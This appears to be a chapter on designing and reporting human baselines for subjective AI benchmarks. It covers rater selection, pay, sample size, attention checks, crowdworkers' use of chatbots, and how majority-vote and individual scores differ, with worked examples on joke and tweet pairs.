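Suppose half of the available raters match the labels on joke pairs 55% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. Without a test, their mean individual accuracy is 60%. If raters must get at least 13 of 20 practice pairs "right", about 25% of the first group and 60% of the second will pass. About 70% of those who pass then come from the second group, and the human score rises to 62%. The effect is small because a test of 20 pairs is noisy. A longer test would separate the groups better and push the score closer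 to 65%, even though no rater's judgement had improved.

### Quotas and "representative" samples

A quota reserves places for a group. Telukunta and colleagues kept 83 participants after attention checks, about five of whom were over 60. To match the census share of 22%, they would have had to reserve 18 places for people over 60 and wait until those places filled.

Some platforms sell a "representative sample" option. On Prolific, this typically fills quotas so that the sample's age, sex and ethnicity match national figures. It would have helped with the shortage of older people and Hispanic participants (3.4%, compared with 18% in the census) in Telukunta and colleagues' study. But it would not have corrected the imbalance in education, which those quotas don't cover. A four-year degree was the highest qualification of 40% of the participants, twice the census share.

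The option does not balance taste in humour, reading habits or time spent online either. People over 60 who do paid tasks on Prolific are probably not typical of their age group, so filling the quota may still leave out the views of older people who rarely use the internet.

A nationally representative sample is also the wrong choice for some purposes. If the aim is to learn how well a typical r/Jokes member predicts the forum's votes, matching the census makes the sample less like the forum's members. Quotas based on interests or use of the forum would be more useful.

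### Pay

Most platforms pay a fixed fee for each task, so the hourly rate depends on how fast people work. Soprano and colleagues paid £1.50 for judging four videos and aimed for £9 an hour. In the first task, where the typical video lasted seven seconds, workers took a median of just under six minutes, which works out at about £15 an hour. In the second task, with videos of nearly a minute, the same fee worked out at about £9.30 an hour. A useful report therefore gives both the fee and the time people took.

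A fixed fee also rewards haste, since raters who click through joke pairs without reading them earn more per hour than raters who think about each one. Careless rating would lead to a low score on a test with correct answers, but on subjective items it's hard to distinguish from unusual taste.

Pay also affects who takes part, because people with better-paid options will turn down a low rate. Tedeschi and colleagues found rates from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour among the human baselines they reviewed, and some benchmarks did not report a rate. They suggest that the $3.60 paid for ReCoRD could be one reason why people scored well below the best models. This is plausible but unproven, because the benchmarks that paid more also used different tasks. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign workers to one of two pay rates for the same items.

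### More raters or more items

The number of judgements a budget buys depends on how long each one takes. If judging a pair of jokes takes 30 seconds and raters earn $12 an hour, 2,000 judgements cost about $200 before platform fees. For pairs of short stories that take ten minutes to read and compare, the same number costs $4,000. With a fixed number of judgements, researchers have to choose between covering more items and having more raters per item.

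The best choice depends on what they want to measure. Three things make the average score uncertain: the items are a sample, and some are easier than others; the raters are a sample, and some match the labels more often than others; and each single answer is partly a matter of luck. The variance of the human score, meaning the square of its standard error, is approximately

*V*(items) / *N* + *V*(raters) / *R* + *V*(rest) / *J*

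where *N* is the number of items, *R* the number of different raters and *J* the total number of judgements. If the budget fixes *J*, adding raters to each item does nothing for the last term, while having fewer items makes the first term larger.

Suppose that raters match the labels 60% of the time on average. From one pair to the next, the share of people who match the label varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and raters' own long-run accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 200 raters who judge ten pairs each, the 2,000 judgements give these 95% margins of error:

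| Joke pairs | Raters per pair | Margin on the average score | Margin on the split within one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | ±2.4 points | cannot be estimated |
| 400 | 5 | ±3.0 points | about ±43 points |
| 200 | 10 | ±3.6 points | about ±30 points |
| 40 | 50 | ±6.6 points | about ±14 points |

If the aim is only to estimate mean individual accuracy, one rater per pair is best. But that design can't show how much people agree, because no two people judge the same pair. Comparing a model's answers with the human split on each item takes dozens of raters per item. Five raters can be too few even to find out which joke most people prefer. If 60% of a population prefer one joke, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will prefer it only 68% of the time.

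Having five raters judge each of 400 pairs is a reasonable compromise for a first baseline. The average is almost as precise as it would be with one rater on each of 2,000 pairs, and the overlapping answers are enough to estimate average agreement between raters.

The margin of error also depends on how many different people do the judging. If 20 raters judged 100 pairs each instead of 200 raters judging ten each, the total number of judgements would be the same, but the margin on the average in the second row would grow from ±3.0 to ±4.5 points. Hiring fewer people saves time on instructions and training but makes the score depend more on their individual tastes.

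GAIN has seven human decisions per scenario, too few to measure compliance precisely on any one scenario, since the share who comply can only move in steps of 14 points. But Kawarada and colleagues mostly report averages over many scenarios, which are more precise. After setting some scenarios aside for development, they had 1,120 human decisions on 160 basic scenarios, so the average compliance rate of 71.8% has a margin of roughly ±3 points. This margin is slightly too narrow because it treats the decisions as independent.

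*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends choosing the sample size with a power calculation. Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. With the usual settings (80% power and a 5% significance level), the standard error can be at most the difference divided by 2.8. To detect a five-point difference between the human score and a model's, it can be at most 1.8 points, if we ignore the uncertainty in the model's score. In the example, 400 pairs with five raters each give a standard error of 1.5 points, which is low enough. Using 40 pairs with 50 raters each gives 3.4 points, which is too high.

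### SuperGLUE and its critics

SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2019, was an influential early attempt to report a human score alongside the models' scores. It reused existing human scores for four tests and collected new ones for the other six on Mechanical Turk.

Workers first trained by reading instructions and judging up to 30 practice examples, checking the correct answer after each one. Those who had completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could go on to the real task. Five workers then judged each item, usually from a random sample of 100 per test, and the majority's answer counted as the human answer. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour in both phases.

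This was more careful than much earlier work, but it measured how well selected and trained workers do as a group of five, not how well a typical person does alone. That is a defensible target for tests with checkable answers. On a subjective test, a median cutoff would favour people who share the taste behind the labels, as in the earlier example with joke pairs.

The creators also tried some more subjective tasks but left them out. One was to estimate how much distress people felt about news stories. Estimates by BERT, a language model from 2018, had a correlation of 0.55 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers' estimates. The model had already beaten the human baseline, so there seemed to be no gap left for models to close. But a stranger may be unable to tell how upset somebody else was, so the low human score need not mean that the workers were careless or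 badly trained.

By 2023, models had overtaken the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests. Tedeschi and colleagues asked whether this made the models superhuman, arguing that the human scores were not comparable with the models' or with each other. The models had answered every test item, whereas people had answered 3% of the items in BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and about a fifth of those in a test of word meanings. Most tests scored people by majority vote, but the word-meaning test averaged their individual scores. The papers often did not describe the raters' backgrounds, and some gave no information about their training.

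A small random sample of 100 items makes the human score imprecise but doesn't favour the models. On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% and the best of the leading models scored 92.4%. With 100 items, the human score has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the model's lead of 3.4 points could be due to the choice of items. Differences in pay, selection and training are more serious, because they can shift the score in one direction however many items people answer.

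Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that the language models of the time were superhuman or that people were still better. Models have improved enormously since then, but the old human scores are no more precise.

### What papers report about their raters

Tedeschi and colleagues asked researchers to report how many raters they hired, how they hired them, and the raters' nationality, languages, expertise and pay. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how often papers include such details. They covered 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, containing 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote something. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details. On a smaller set of papers that people had also coded, its output agreed with the final human coding about as well as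 two human coders agreed with each other.

Most of the descriptions covered the basics: 90% said where the raters came from, at least in broad terms such as "crowdworkers" or "students", and 86% gave the number of items. But only 24% mentioned the raters' language proficiency and 19% any training. Other details became more common over time:

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
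| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether the raters were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific rate or amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |

The rise in reporting of raters' education is partly due to the coding rules. The model counted education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts, and the share of tasks with expert raters rose from 19% to 37%. The figures for age and gender are more reliable because papers had to give actual numbers to be counted. Even in the later period, the raters' ages were missing for more than nine out of ten tasks.

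These percentages may still be too favourable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found most of their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", so they were more likely to miss papers that focus less on their raters. However, researchers may have collected details that they did not report.

Papers on subjective topics such as humour, sentiment and hate speech were no better overall, although raters' backgrounds matter most for these topics. They relied more on crowdworkers than other papers did, and mentioned native speakers somewhat more often. Reporting was already improving before 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that covers human raters, and it improved more slowly afterwards. The checklist may have come too late to make a visible difference, because good practice was already spreading.

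About one in ten of the recorded tasks measured human performance. Their descriptions tended to be more complete than those of studies in which people rate a model's output, but less complete than those of studies that build a dataset.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a paper by Haber and colleagues (2023) on online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. Haber and colleagues hired 14 people through Upwork, another crowdworking platform, to label 15,000 comments from Singaporean social media. They report in a few sentences that 11 were Indonesian and two Malaysian, that ten were women, and that eight were under 30 and the other six in their thirties. They also describe the raters' ethnicity, languages and training. Readers can therefore see that nobody over 40 took part and that none of those who gave a nationality was Singaporean.

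### What to state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has two levels, a minimum and "full credit". It was written for expert tests in biology and chemistry, but most of its items on human baselines also apply to jokes and stories. The table applies them to an invented baseline on 400 joke pairs.

| What to state | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters and their qualifications | Minimum | 200 adults, all native speakers of English |
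| How they were recruited, and likely sampling biases | Full credit | Prolific, US residents only, places released over five days, few people over 60 |
| Summary statistics | Minimum | Mean individual accuracy of 60% |
| Uncertainty, and why these statistics were chosen | Full credit | ±3 points; an individual score, because the model also answered alone |
| Differences from the model's test | Full credit | Each rater judged 10 pairs, the model all 400 |
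| Time allowed and resources | Minimum | 15 minutes, no web search or AI tools |
| Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems | Full credit | $1 for the task; median of 30 seconds per pair; six people left early |

Reporting only raters' qualifications is too narrow for subjective items, since a habit of reading r/Jokes may be much better evidence than a degree that somebody can judge a joke. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting characteristics such as age, gender and country for subjective tasks, and political orientation where it is relevant. They add that researchers shouldn't collect sensitive information they don't need. For a joke baseline, age, country, first language and familiarity with the forum would be a sensible minimum. The report should also include the exact wording of the question, since raters may have given their own taste or predicted other people's.

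Tedeschi and colleagues also recommend publishing the individual answers and profiles of the raters. Other researchers can then recalculate the human score with a different method or for a different group of people. Before publishing, researchers have to get the raters' consent and remove identifying details, which is much easier if they plan for it before recruitment.

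## Attention checks and raters who use AI

Some raters who pass every recruitment filter will still click through the joke pairs without reading them, and their scores won't necessarily show it. Many researchers therefore add attention checks and exclude the people who fail. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) found that 42% of the 139 articles published by one psychology journal in 2019 did this. Since then, researchers have also had to worry about raters who use a chatbot to do the task.

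### Six kinds of check

| Check | Example in a joke baseline | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A long introduction to a pair ends with "Ignore the jokes and choose the one on the right" | People who skip instructions | People who read instructions but not jokes |
| Dummy item with a prescribed answer | One of the two "jokes" reads "Choose this one to show that you are reading" | People who don't read the items | Random clickers who get lucky |
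| Easy factual question | "What is 3 × 4?" | Random clicking | People who notice the easy question but skim the jokes |
| Repeated item | The same pair 20 pairs later, with the sides swapped | Random clicking, or always choosing the same side | People who remember their first answer |
| Time limit | At least five seconds per pair | Clicking faster than anyone can read | People who leave the pair open and do something else |
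| Written justification | "Why did you find this joke funnier?" | People who have nothing to say about the joke | Reasons written by a chatbot |

Psychologists call the hidden instruction an instructional manipulation check. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) used one that looks like an ordinary question about which sports people play. The accompanying text tells respondents to select only "other" and type "I read the instructions". This check is harder to pass than a plain request to select "Slightly disagree", because skimmers see a familiar question and answer it.

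Kawarada and colleagues added dummy scenarios to GAIN with instructions to select a particular action, and discarded every answer from workers who failed. Dummy items have the advantage of looking like the real ones. With GAIN's three options, a worker clicking at random has a one-in-three chance of passing one dummy and a one-in-nine chance of passing two.

Factual questions used as attention checks should be simple. A sum, for example, leaves less room for interpretation than the absurd statements some researchers prefer. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, describe an attentive participant who responded to the statement "All my friends are aliens" by saying that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere.

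Douglas and colleagues also asked people whether the government should invest in green energy, and repeated the question 21 questions later. The correlation between the two answers was 0.87 on Prolific and 0.54 on Mechanical Turk. A low correlation suggests that a group's answers are unreliable, but one changed answer is weak evidence that a particular rater is. A rater asked twice which of two jokes is funnier, for example, may change their answer because they find both equally funny. Repeated items are therefore better for reporting how consistent a group is than for deciding whom to exclude.

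Douglas and colleagues set a minimum time by having an assistant complete the survey as quickly as possible while still reading every question, which took three minutes. About 90% of Prolific participants and 83% of Mechanical Turk workers took longer.

Written answers take more work to check. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, asked people to define "digital privacy", then read every definition and rejected nonsense and any text that appeared word for word at least five times. On Mechanical Turk 39% failed, compared with less than 1% on Prolific.

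### When the check is an opinion

An attention check can exclude careful raters if its answer only seems obvious. For example, a researcher might pair a joke that has 20,000 upvotes with one that has five, and exclude anyone who prefers the second. But a rater can read both jokes carefully and still prefer the unpopular one.

Suppose that, of 100 raters, 70 share most of the forum's taste, 20 read carefully but like different jokes, and 10 click at random.

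| Raters | Number | Labels matched | Number who pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the forum's taste | 70 | 70% | 63 |
| Attentive, with different tastes | 20 | 45% | 8 |
| Click at random | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 63% | 76 |

The 76 people who pass have a mean individual accuracy of 66%, three points higher than the whole group. Of the 24 who fail, 19 were reading the jokes, and half of the random clickers pass. Excluding only the random clickers would have raised the score to 64%. The exclusions also increase agreement. If all the pairs are alike, the chance that two raters choose the same joke rises from 53% to 55%. A model that scores 65% is two points above the human score before the exclusions and one point below it afterwards.

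Excluding raters because they often disagree with the majority has the same effect. This exclusion can be reasonable on a test with correct answers, where frequent disagreement usually means frequent mistakes, but when raters are judging jokes, it removes some of the variation that the baseline should measure.

The better checks, such as a plain instruction or a question about content ("Which joke mentioned a conference?"), have answers that don't depend on taste. For survey experiments, *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023) proposes a similar check, which asks people to read a mock text and answer objective questions about it. Researchers can also randomise which joke appears on the left. A rater who reads and judges ten pairs then has only about a 1 in 500 chance of choosing the same side every time, whatever their taste.

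An attention check on a subjective task can have a right answer, as it does in video rating. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) had people compare an original clip with a processed copy, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They included "gold" questions, whose answers they knew because they had damaged one of the clips themselves. A damaged clip is a safer check than a joke that nobody should like, because blurring a video makes it objectively less sharp.

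Even so, some workers passed without judging the videos. Naderi and Cutler retested 26 workers with suspicious records, and 15 failed only when the researchers changed a file property that had no visible effect. With the old gold questions, workers gave a lightly compressed clip an average rating of −1.9, although it should have looked the same as the original. With new questions that removed this shortcut, the average was −0.1. Using the new questions, the researchers rejected 38.8% of submissions on Mechanical Turk.

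The two platforms also differed in how often people worked through a remote desktop, a connection to a computer elsewhere that can hide a worker's location and alter the video. Over six months, Naderi and Cutler detected this at least once for 68% of 1,834 Mechanical Turk workers who were supposedly in the United States. In a similar study on Prolific, the figure was 3% of 3,180 participants. A remote connection affects jokes less than videos, but a false location would still matter for a baseline meant to represent Americans.

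### How many people the checks exclude

A useful exclusion rule specifies how many failed checks disqualify a rater. Suppose an attentive rater accidentally fails each check 5% of the time, and a random clicker fails each one half the time. With three checks, excluding anyone who fails at least one removes 88% of the random clickers but also 14% of the attentive raters. Excluding only those who fail at least two removes half of the random clickers and fewer than 1% of the attentive raters.

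Researchers should choose the exclusion rule before they see the answers. In the invented example, the human score could be 63%, 64% or 66%, depending on which raters they exclude, and someone who expects humans to beat the model may find the rule that gives 66% the most sensible. Writing the rule in a dated plan prevents this. Reporting the score with and without exclusions lets readers see how much the rule matters. Exclusions can also leave some items with too few answers for a majority vote.

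*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and a model can do better together than the model alone. The researchers recruited 424 people on Prolific for the human baseline, mixed three simple factual and instruction checks into the task, and excluded four people. They excluded participants who "failed to pass 1 out of 3 attention checks", which could mean that one failure was enough to exclude someone or that one pass was enough to keep them. They also excluded few people from two other groups, which received help from the model.

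*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which compared lay people, law students and lawyers with language models, lost more of its Prolific participants to a single check.

| Study | Platform | Check | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, human baseline | Prolific | Factual and instruction checks | 4 of 424 |
| Xu and colleagues, people shown the model's top two answers | Prolific | Same | 0 of 46 |
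| Xu and colleagues, people given subtasks | Prolific | Same | 3 of 62 |
| *Generative Gap Filling* | Prolific | One attention check | About 35 of 500 |
| Tang and colleagues | Prolific | One instruction check | About 8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Written definition | 39% |
| Naderi and Cutler | Mechanical Turk | Gold questions | 38.8% of submissions |

The baseline figure in Xu and colleagues' study may be low partly because they recruited from a pool of "AI taskers" whom Prolific had already tested and who had experience evaluating models.

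Combining many criteria removes far more people than attention checks alone. More than 98% of Douglas and colleagues' Prolific participants passed each of five attention checks. But the researchers counted someone as a high-quality respondent only if they also took at least three minutes, had a location that no other participant shared, reported that their own data were good, and met a few other conditions. 68% of Prolific participants and 26% of Mechanical Turk workers qualified. Some of the rest were probably careful people who lived near another participant.

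### The dispute over checks on Prolific

Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) left out attention checks in *URL Inspection Tasks*, which tested ways to help people notice fraudulent links. They argued that checks are not recommended on Prolific, do not seem to improve the data there, and can make people more attentive than usual. They excluded only six of their American participants, for reasons such as giving answers that did not match their Prolific profiles.

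The studies they cite support parts of this argument. Tang and colleagues do advise against checks on Prolific. They put 30 questions about privacy and security to two samples of 800 Prolific users and compared the answers with those from a national Pew Research Center survey. Excluding the 8% who failed an instruction check did not bring the answers significantly closer to the national ones, though on Mechanical Turk excluding people who failed the written check did bring them significantly closer.

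However, matching the national population is a different goal from removing careless answers, and 8% of a sample can't move an average very far. If attentive raters match 62% of the labels on joke pairs and 8% of the sample clicks at random, the human score falls by one point, to 61%. If 39% click at random, it falls to 57%. This difference may mostly explain why checks seemed to help on one platform and not on the other. One point can still matter when a model and people have similar scores.

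The study by Douglas and colleagues is weaker support for leaving out checks. They found good data on Prolific, but they used five checks to do so, and write that the known problems do not mean researchers should abandon attention checks altogether. Prolific also disagrees with Lain and colleagues, and advocates checks as "an extra line of defence" in *We've updated our attention and comprehension check guidance*.

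There is better evidence for the concern that attention checks change people's behaviour. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It’s a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on “Tricky” Tasks*, gave people a hidden instruction either before or after a set of puzzles. In one puzzle, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. People did better on the puzzles when the hidden instruction came first, presumably because it had taught them to look for tricks.

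Hauser and colleagues then tried the same kind of trap with ordinary survey questions. The trap did not change well-known biases, such as the effect of option order, although the samples were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a modest change. Asking raters which joke they like is probably closer to a survey question than to the widget puzzle. Detecting irony may be closer to the puzzle, because a rater who expects tricks will look for a second meaning.

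Lain and colleagues had a particular reason to worry about extra attention, since they were studying how inattentive people fall for fraud. A little extra attention does less harm in most human baselines, which are meant to show what people think when they do read the items. Plain instructions and questions about content seem worth including on Prolific. A trap, if used, can go after the last real item.

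### How many crowdworkers use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely, partly because some count the people who have ever used it and others count the tasks they used it for. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the times of their chats to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model then judged whether the worker had used ChatGPT to help with the study.

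Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1% of submissions. 21 people accounted for 64% of those submissions. The rate did not detectably increase over more than three years.

This is the best evidence available for Prolific because it doesn't rely on workers admitting to AI use or on guesses based on writing style. The estimate could be too low, since about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group regularly used ChatGPT. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study, while an indirect method that hid individual answers gave 14%.

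Other studies found higher rates of AI use where people had to write. Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed around 800 people on Prolific, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third had used language models for some of their survey work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something while answering an open-ended question. That figure is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy and paste for other reasons.

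In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had no proof in individual cases, but a few wrong guesses are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

All of these figures concern people who consult a chatbot. An AI agent can also complete a survey on its own, but this still seems to be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) cites Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, who says the company's researchers recruited 5,200 participants across ten platforms and found agents at a rate of 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on the others. Prolific has an obvious interest in this result, but Sehgal and colleagues, who are independent researchers, also reported a low figure.

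### What the checks can still detect

Passing an ordinary attention check is no longer good evidence that a human answered, because these checks were designed to catch people who don't read the questions, and language models do read them. Xu and Malkin note that models answer typical instruction and comprehension questions arguably better than humans do. Bradley writes that when Prolific's researchers ran agents through their own survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure of quality.

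Checks designed to detect AI work better. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed a video-based check. Other methods record behaviour such as typing, pasting and switching between windows. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes one such tool for open-ended questions and another, launched in February 2026, that looks for automated respondents on all question types.

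The company reports that 98.7% of the answers flagged by the first tool in its tests involved AI, and that the tool wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI use was in the tests. If 1% of 10,000 submissions involve AI, the tool will wrongly flag about 59 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Even if it also catches all 100 that involve AI, more than a third of the submissions it flags will be genuine.

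The tool for open-ended questions also doesn't apply to a baseline in which raters only click on a joke. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other personal responses. Asking raters to justify their choices in writing gives researchers text to examine, but it also makes the task more tedious, and raters could hand that work to a chatbot.

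### What researchers do about it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. Experienced researchers had noticed them more often, so some of the other 56 may have missed them.

The most common clues were a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast completion, each named by 64% of the 44. Only five researchers had used automated detectors. Both clues are fallible because some people write like a chatbot and others are just quick. Relying on them can exclude real raters for a personal trait, much as if they were excluded for an unusual sense of humour.

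Among those who had taken precautions, 68% had warned workers about AI use, 61% had added attention checks and 32% had disabled copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin tested two such measures. When they asked 50 participants on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that any did. But fewer than one in ten had seemed to use it without the request, so the sample was too small to show much. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use, but the answers were worse.

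Of the researchers who found suspected AI answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% kept them without special treatment (researchers could give more than one response). Workers who use AI are unlikely to lose pay for it. In studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions for which researchers had made a payment decision. The researchers approved and paid for all 60.

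Researchers building a baseline on joke pairs can, with little effort, ask raters not to use AI. At the end, they can ask whether raters used it anyway and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Limiting how many pairs each person judges also helps. Someone who uses a chatbot throughout supplies 5% of the answers if 20 raters judge 100 pairs each, but only 0.5% if 200 raters judge ten pairs each.

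### What a contaminated baseline measures

If some of the "human" answers come from a chatbot, the benchmark partly compares a model with other models. Suppose people match 60% of the labels and the tested model matches 80%. If 10% of the "human" answers come from the tested model, the human score rises to 62% and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. If a share *c* of the answers comes from the tested model, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *c*. With the 1% share that Sehgal and colleagues found, the gap in this example would still be 19.8 points, but with a share of 80% it would be only 4.

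The contamination can also lower the human score, if the model is worse than people at matching the labels. Either way, it makes the model look more human-like than it is. If 60% of people prefer one of two jokes and the model always chooses that one, replacing 10% of the human answers with the model's changes the split from 60–40 to 64–36. People then seem to agree with each other more than they do, and the model seems closer to them.

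Some studies allow AI tools. Xu and colleagues told their human baseline participants that they could use the internet and AI tools but must not rely exclusively on AI, and disabled copying and pasting. Participants had to be fluent in English, use a desktop or laptop, and have an approval rate of at least 80%. They earned £15 an hour and answered about 18 questions each, in 53 minutes on average. The questions covered general and expert knowledge, long texts, and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Three to five people answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

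Xu and colleagues call this condition "unassisted", meaning that the researchers supplied no AI answers, but participants were still free to consult a chatbot. On average, individuals answered 43.5% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%. If everyone had passed the questions to a model that good, the two scores would have been close, so most participants probably did much of the work themselves. It is unclear how much help they got from AI, and they might have scored lower without it.

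Allowing AI makes sense when the aim is to measure how well people do with the tools they normally have. It makes less sense for a baseline on jokes, because a rater who asks a chatbot which joke is funnier is no longer reporting a human preference. Prolific asks participants not to use language models unless a study explicitly permits them, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Researchers should still state their own rule for each baseline, so that readers know whether "human" means a person alone or a person with a chatbot.

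## Turning many raters' answers into one human score

After recruiting raters and excluding some, researchers have a grid of answers, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. They can turn this grid into one human score in several ways, and the results can differ by more than ten points.

### Three ways to score the same answers

Mean individual accuracy, the average of the raters' individual scores, measures how well a typical rater does alone. Majority-vote accuracy, which counts only the most common answer to each item, measures how well the raters do as a group. Best-rater accuracy, the highest individual score, is meant to show how well a person can do.

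Suppose three raters each match the label on two of three joke pairs, so their mean individual accuracy is 67%. If each of them misses a different pair, two out of three are right on every pair and the majority vote scores 100%. If they all miss the same pair, the majority vote scores 67%.

The right score depends on the claim: researchers need mean individual accuracy to say that a model beats the average person, but they need a panel's score to say that it can replace a panel of five. Readers have to check which one a paper used, since even SuperGLUE's human scores mixed majority votes with an average of individuals' scores.

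Best-rater accuracy is the hardest to interpret because it reflects luck as well as skill. If 100 people tossed a coin for each of 20 joke pairs, the luckiest would probably match at least 15 labels, or 75%. Researchers can reduce this problem by finding the best rater on half the items and reporting that person's score on the other half.

### How a majority can beat its members

If *n* raters answer independently, each with probability *p* of matching the label, and *n* is odd, the probability that the majority matches it is

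*P* = Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where *k* is the number of raters who are right and *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from *n*. With five raters who are each right 62% of the time, the terms are:

- three right: 10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² = 34.4%
- four right: 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 = 28.1%
- all five right: 0.62⁵ = 9.2%

If five raters independently answer a question with two options, and each is right 62% of the time, their majority vote is right about 72% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy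 of five raters to 41%.

Pooling labels also increases agreement between models and human coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models generally agreed more with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders. The majority vote of several models agreed more with individual coders than the average model did.

### A hundred pairs of tweets

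Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, studied whether a tweet's wording affects how widely it spreads. Famous authors and popular topics attract retweets whatever the wording, so the researchers looked for pairs of tweets in which the same author had posted the same link with different text. They found 1.77 million such pairs.

They kept only pairs posted within 12 hours of each other by authors with more than 5,000 followers, because identical tweets posted under those conditions got similar numbers of retweets. They then dropped the half with the most similar wording and kept the pairs with the largest differences in retweets. This left 11,404 pairs, and the reference label for each was the tweet with more retweets. In one pair, both tweets asked for help keeping food trucks in business. The one that reminded readers how food trucks had saved them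 from hunger got 2 retweets, and the one that praised the trucks as small local businesses got 13.

For the human baseline, Tan and colleagues drew 100 pairs at random and divided them into five tasks of 20. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to predict which tweet in each pair other people would be more likely to retweet and to give a short reason. Workers could also mark a choice as a close call. The 106 workers, nine of whom completed all five tasks, provided 39 judgements on each pair. The reasons convinced the researchers that the workers had made an effort, but some workers may have given their own preference instead of a prediction. One justified a choice between the food truck tweets by saying which one they liked more.

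The researchers also trained a classifier, a simple model that weighed word counts and 39 other features, such as length and resemblance to newspaper headlines. It was right on 66.5% of the 11,404 pairs, each tested after the model had trained on others from the set, and on 65.6% of 1,770 new pairs.

| Human score | Result | Classifier compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 106 workers | 61.3% | 4 to 5 points ahead |
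| All 3,900 judgements pooled | 62.4% | 3 to 4 points ahead |
| Majority of 39 judgements per pair | 73% | About 7 points behind |
| Best worker, on 20 pairs | 85% | About 19 points behind |

The average across workers counts each worker equally, while the pooled figure gives more weight to those who completed more tasks. Leaving out the 587 close calls would raise the pooled figure to 63.8%.

Tan and colleagues correctly report that their classifier beat the average person. If they had used the majority vote as the human score, the classifier would have scored lower than the humans. Both comparisons are approximate because the classifier and the workers judged different pairs. The majority vote's 73% also has a margin of error of about ±9 points, because it is based on only 100 pairs.

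The best worker's score of 85% was probably mostly luck. If all 106 workers had been equally good, with a 61.3% chance of being right on each of 20 pairs, about two of them would have scored 85% or more. About 11 would have scored below 50%, and in the study eight did. The workers may have differed less in skill than their scores suggest.

### Why 39 raters did little better than five

If 39 independent raters are each right 62.4% of the time, the formula predicts that their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. The workers' majority vote was right 73% of the time, slightly more often than the formula predicts for five such raters.

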